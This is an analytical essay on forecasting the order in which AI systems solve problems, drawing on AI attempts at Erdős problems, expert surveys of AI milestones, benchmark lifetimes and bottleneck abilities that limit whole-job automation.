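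A correct proof may also be of little use to other mathematicians if they can't understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. A pass-or-fail ranking gives that proof the same credit as a clear one. Separate scores for correctness, clarity and new ideas would show that it was less clear.

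New ideas are the hardest of these to score. OpenAI had announced ten other results in August, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Reuse can still impress the person whose ideas are reused. Reacting to the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". In Boden's terms, this reuse looks like combination or exploration. It may take years to judge whether any of the manuscripts contains a transformation.

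The release helped solve more of the problems Bloom selected. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts. The list counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and the extra solutions don't change Astra's score of 2 in the fixed-budget test.

### Did the easiest problems fall first?

Across all Erdős problems, AI does seem to have solved easier ones first. Many of those it solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known methods, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Bloom estimated that by August AI had solved only three to five problems as significant and difficult as the 68. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* reports that the first problem AI solved in a different Epoch AI collection of open problems was one its contributor had rated only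 "Moderately Interesting". That rating measures importance, though, and an unimportant problem can be very hard.

Expert opinion seems to be a poorer guide to difficulty among the hardest problems. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Tim Santens, another mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts, had considered it "complete science fiction". OpenAI now claims a proof, while thousands of the other problems it posed remain unsolved. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI didn't follow its usual procedure in its work on this function, so the claimed proof doesn't show that the problem was easier for the model than those it failed to solve.

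Overall success rates also don't suggest that problems with a higher reputation are harder for AI. AI solved 25% of Bloom's selection, compared with 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, even counting partial solutions. This comparison is rough because Bloom's problems received many extra attempts and come mostly from fields that may suit AI, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how difficult the 4,000 were. OpenAI hasn't said which of them the model failed to solve, so mathematicians can't check whether it failed on the ones they would have expected.

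A proper test would need a ranking made in advance. Bloom chose the 68 problems but didn't publish a ranking of them. Suppose he had divided them into an easier half and a harder half before Astra's attempts. If his division were no better than chance, all five of Astra's solutions would fall in the easier half only about 3% of the time. Even five solutions could therefore have provided useful evidence. Several experts could produce a finer ranking by comparing the problems in pairs, and their answers could be combined with the Bradley–Terry model.

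### Is creativity a separate dimension?

An AI with strong technical skills but almost no creativity should fail at problems that need new ideas. Bloom thought any solution to one of the 68 problems would very probably contain important new ideas, though he allowed that some might have surprisingly simple solutions. A quarter of them were solved within about two months, many by one company's model, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that AI has almost no creativity. Some of the solved problems may not have needed creativity after all, but defending the claim this way is convincing only with an independent reason for each problem, such as an expert's finding that the proof merely adapts a known one.

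The results don't show that creativity and general capability are the same thing either. In the fixed-budget test, four models solved nothing and one solved two problems. No two models each solved a problem the other missed, so the results would fit a single ranking however many abilities the problems required. If one model did better on open problems and another did better on equally technical problems with known solutions, that would be evidence that creativity is a separate dimension.

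The separation between solving problems and finding them may be clearer. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures only solving, while Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

The ability to find problems can also be ranked, though more slowly. Models and mathematicians could each propose conjectures in the same field, and experts who didn't know the source could compare them in pairs. Later work would show which conjectures were useful. If the models that solved the most problems proposed the least useful conjectures, a single ranking could not cover both solving and finding problems. In METR's November tests, the models failed to design useful evaluations, which hints at such a gap.

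## Forecasting the order in which problems are solved

A forecaster with a correct single ranking of problems knows which one AI will solve next, but not when. Suppose the best system stands at 4 on the scale and two unsolved problems stand at 5 and 7. If capability rises by one point a year, AI will solve them after one year and three years. If it rises by three points a year, AI will solve them in the same order, after four months and one year.

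If capability has several dimensions, the order also depends on which abilities developers choose to improve.

### How an index can pick the wrong problem

Suppose problem A requires a mathematical ability of 7 and no vision, problem B requires a visual ability of 5 and no mathematics, and an index averages the two abilities.

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Index | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
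| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | failed | failed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | failed | failed |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | failed | failed |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | solved | failed |

The abilities rose together from system 1 to system 2. If that had continued, AI would have solved B at an index of 5 and A at an index of 7, so a forecaster using the index would expect B first. But the developer then put all its effort into mathematics. System 3 reached an index of 5 but still failed B, and system 4 solved A.

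This can't be predicted from the first two systems' scores, because two abilities that rise together produce the same scores as one. Knowing both abilities isn't enough to predict the order either. After system 2, solving A takes three more points of mathematics and solving B takes one more point of vision, so A comes first only if mathematics improves more than three times as fast as vision. A forecast of the order therefore depends on predicting what developers will work on.

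Some problems will be solved in the same order whatever developers do. Suppose problem C requires 8 in mathematics and 6 in vision. Any system that can solve C can also solve A and B, so AI can't solve C before A or B, except by luck.

### The forecasts of 2016

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Levermore (2023) compared the median forecasts with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years later. Because a feasible task could still take a year to achieve, he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. These are some of the milestones.

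| Milestone | Years until even odds | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | yes |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | no |
| Beat the best Starcraft players | 5 | no |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.5 | no |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | yes |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 10 | yes |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | no |

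The experts were about right on how many milestones would be met. Levermore estimates that they expected about nine of the 32 by then, and he counts ten.

The experts did less well at predicting the order. Pairing each of the ten achieved milestones with each of the 22 others gives 220 pairs. The experts had put the achieved milestone first in 105 pairs, the other one first in 57, and both on the same date in 58. So when they expected one milestone before the other, they were right 65% of the time.

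Even this result depends heavily on four problems that the experts placed at least 20 years away: translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam and proving publishable theorems. Among the remaining problems, the experts ordered 65 pairs correctly and 57 incorrectly, which is little better than chance.

Levermore is somewhat more favourable to the experts. He uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21, and their score rose to 0.31 when he shuffled their dates among the milestones. He takes this as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest.

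But he shuffled the dates only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who also expected nine successes but gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22 without ranking anything. Levermore thinks his method penalises the experts unfairly because it rounds their probabilities down, so they may have known more about the order than these scores suggest.

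In Levermore's assessment, AI progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Separate abilities that improve at different rates would produce this pattern, but so would a single ranking in which writing programs was always easier than folding laundry, if the experts had misjudged both. A wrong forecast shows only that the forecasters didn't know the order in which problems would be solved. Ruling out a single order of difficulty requires two systems that each solve a problem the other can't.

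Developers' interests also affect the record. The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, but Levermore could count only what somebody had done and made public. For example, perhaps nobody with enough resources cared about Angry Birds.

People can disagree even about whether a milestone has been reached. The experts in the survey expected AI to beat professional game testers at all Atari games by 2026. *Atari early*, a post by the survey's organisers, treats this milestone as reached ahead of time, while Levermore counts it as not reached by 2023.

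### Theorems before laundry

AI Impacts has repeated the survey several times. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report forecasts for 39 tasks from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The respondents expected AI to fold laundry before it could win the Putnam, and to install the wiring in a new house before it could write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

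The mathematical part of this order already looks wrong. By 2026, AI had passed expert baselines in competition mathematics, while people still had a clear advantage in physical work. GPT-6 Astra had also proved a conjecture from 1962, one of the Erdős problems that Bloom selected. If that conjecture counts as a long-standing problem, AI can't have written a bestseller 20 years before solving one, because no AI could write a bestseller in 2006.

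The theorem milestone is stricter because AI has to routinely come up with publishable theorems as well as prove them, and it has shown much less ability to find good problems than to solve them. It is hard to establish whether AI could write a bestseller, because sales also depend on marketing and on what readers think of AI authors.

Erdil's rule, which is based on how far the best people are ahead of the average, did better because it puts mathematics early and skilled manual work late. But Erdil wrote in 2024, when there was more progress to learn from than in 2016.

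The surveys are also inconsistent about when the last problems will be solved. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. They put the automation of surgery after 2047 too, although surgery consists of tasks.

The inconsistency remains in the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024 and forecast that AI would be able to do all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098.

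Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible reason is that the survey first asks about four specific occupations, then asks respondents to name one that will be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest case may give a later date than people who are thinking of tasks in general.

The wording of the question also affects the predicted dates. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year for a given probability expected machines to do every task within 17 years, while those asked to give the probability for a given year expected it to take 34. The wording can also change the predicted order, because it doesn't shift every date equally. Levermore checked ten milestones from 2016 and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

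These problems make the surveys a poor guide to the order in which milestones are reached, though they may still be useful for predicting the overall pace. On the evidence from 2016, a forecaster would have done about as well by predicting that nine milestones would be reached, without saying which ones.

### How long a hard problem lasts

A benchmark's lifetime, the time from its release until the best systems solve nearly all of it, seems to offer another way to check a ranking, but some hard problems have lasted only a short time. Grace and colleagues note that an April 2024 report on AI progress listed competition-level mathematics among the areas where AI trailed people. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A quarter of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems lasted no more than about two months.

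Some easy problems also remain unsolved only briefly. After Expertium complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't write exactly 269 words, one reader gave the same task to OpenAI's o3 and reported that it succeeded. Expertium had also said that Gemini couldn't finish the game *Pokémon*, but later added a correction because Gemini had finished it.

Other weaknesses last longer. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who coined the term "jagged frontier", describes several in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. AI systems were already very good at hard mathematics when they still did badly at relatively simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. They also didn't permanently remember what they learned from a new task, and this had barely improved while their reading, mathematics and reasoning got much better. Any new employee can remember what they learn on the job, so a ranking based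 on what people find hard would put this ability among the easiest.

A benchmark's lifetime, meaning how long it lasts before AI solves it, is a misleading measure of difficulty because it depends on when the benchmark is published. Suppose capability rises by one point a year. A benchmark with a difficulty of 8 that is published when the best system is at 2 will last six years. One with a difficulty of 10 that is published when the best system is at 8 will last only two, although it is harder. Short lifetimes for recent benchmarks therefore don't show that they were easy, or that progress has sped up. The date when AI solves a benchmark is more useful for checking a ranking than the benchmark's lifetime.

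### The dispute over intelligence charts

AI is about as good as an expert at some things and useless at others that seem closely related. Expertium wants people to stop making the popular charts that show AI progress as a line rising past a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein. These charts suggest that AI is ten times worse than people at everything and catching up everywhere at once.

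One reader agrees that a single variable describes current models poorly but defends the chart. The reader expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. Expertium replies that the line would describe the trend badly even if that happened.

Suppose AI overtakes people at ten kinds of work, one every six months from January 2025 to July 2029. A chart with a single crossing point in April 2027 would be off by at most 27 months for any of them, an error too small to notice if the chart covers a century. But in April 2027 AI would be ahead in five of the ten, and an employer who needed to know which five couldn't find out from the chart.

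So the chart's value depends on its use and on how long the transition lasts. If every task counts, the transition has already lasted for decades. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and according to Levermore, robots still couldn't fold laundry as well as people in 2023. The reader's claim relies on the word "almost", which excludes tasks that are solved very early or very late.

The 2016 survey gives the reader some support. For 25 of the 32 milestones, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of success was five to ten years away, so they expected most of the milestones to be reached within a few years of each other. However, 15 of those dates were exactly ten years away, which may reflect a preference for round numbers more than a belief that so many tasks would be achieved at about the same time. The milestones also aren't a representative sample of human work.

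A similar disagreement concerns what happens after AI catches up with people on average. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows in every direction. On this view, AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but this stops mattering once it runs one better than any person. Mollick replies that AI may become superhuman in many areas and still never cover everything people do, particularly if memory turns out to be harder to solve than researchers expect.

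Both disputes are partly about measurable facts. Researchers could draw a random sample of tasks from people's working lives and record when AI surpasses people at 10% of the tasks and when it reaches 90%. If the gap were four years, the chart would be a fair summary for anyone thinking in decades, but if it were 30 years, Expertium would be right even about the long run.

### When the weakest ability decides

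An average success rate across steps can be badly misleading about whether AI can automate a whole job. Suppose a job has five necessary steps, and AI succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, AI completes the whole job 33% of the time.

| Change | Average over the steps | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 33% |
| Four strong steps improve to 100% | 88% | 40% |
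| Weak step improves to 80% | 92% | 65% |

Improving the weak step doubles the success rate, although it raises the average by only 8 points, while perfecting the four strong steps helps very little. Mollick expects AI to advance in sudden jumps for this reason. A single weakness can hold back a whole area of work, and make it seem that AI will never do it, until developers fix that weakness.

One of his examples is a study of Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what is known about a treatment. With suitable prompts and support, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 reviews in two days, the equivalent of about 12 years of human work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, though a person still had to deal with them.

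Whether this counts as a success for automation depends on what is being forecast. The files and the emails determine when reviews will need no people, so a forecast of that date should focus on them. A forecast of how much labour AI will save should use the average across all the parts, weighted by how much time each takes. By that measure, AI had already done nearly all the work.

The average is also the better guide when people can redistribute the work. If AI does nine tenths of the work in each of ten similar jobs, one person may be able to do the remaining tenth of all ten. The other nine people would then no longer be needed, even though no job is fully automated.

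A weak ability matters less if there is a way around it. For a long time, AI companies tried to make slides by having models write code, and the results were dull. Then Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a single picture. A forecaster waiting for better slide-making code would have missed this.

The weakest ability may also improve faster than its past trend suggests, because developers concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. Mollick says this happened with mathematics. Forecasts that extend each ability's trend separately are therefore likely to predict dates that are too late for bottlenecks that companies can fix, though not for those they work on without success, as has happened so far with memory.

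Other bottlenecks don't depend on ability. AI may find promising drugs much faster than people can, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and follow them over time, and regulators have to review the applications. No scale of problem difficulty can forecast how long these steps take.

### Choosing a scale and checking the choice

A forecaster should start with the question, since no scale suits all of them.

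| Question | Scale to use | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models will do better on a new benchmark that resembles existing ones? | A general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index | The lower-ranked model often wins by more than chance would explain |
| Which of two software tasks of very different length will AI manage first? | Human working time | AI reliably does the long task but keeps failing the short one |
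| Which of several text problems can a particular model solve? | Demand levels for each ability | The model solves one group of problems and fails another with the same ratings |
| Which open mathematical problem will AI solve first? | Experts' comparisons of problems in pairs | AI solves the problems in an order unrelated to the experts' ranking |
| When could AI do a whole job without people? | The forecast date for the weakest necessary ability | AI does the whole job while that ability is still missing |
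| How much working time could AI save? | An average over tasks, weighted by hours | People save far less time than the average implies |

A scale that works for one question can fail for another. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

Forecasters can also combine scales if they are unsure which is best. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each forecaster weights three ways of predicting when AI will automate coding. One uses time horizons and another uses *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters find it much easier to say what level of uplift would correspond to automated coding than what time horizon would. That is a good reason to use uplift for this forecast, even though time horizons have a longer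 record.

Whichever scale they choose, forecasters should publish their ranking before the results come in, along with rules for deciding when AI has solved each problem. Without such rules, people may disagree about when a problem was solved, as they did with Atari. Forecasters can then count how often AI solves the easier-ranked problem in a pair before the harder-ranked one, which tests the order even if every predicted date is wrong.

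To choose between two scales, forecasters need pairs of problems that the scales rank in opposite orders. Nearly any scale will put a school sum before a research project, so getting that pair right is no reason to prefer one scale to another. House wiring and publishable theorems are a much better pair, because the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to manage the wiring first, and Erdil's rule predicts the reverse. With ten such pairs and no problem in more than one of them, a scale that was no better than chance would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time.
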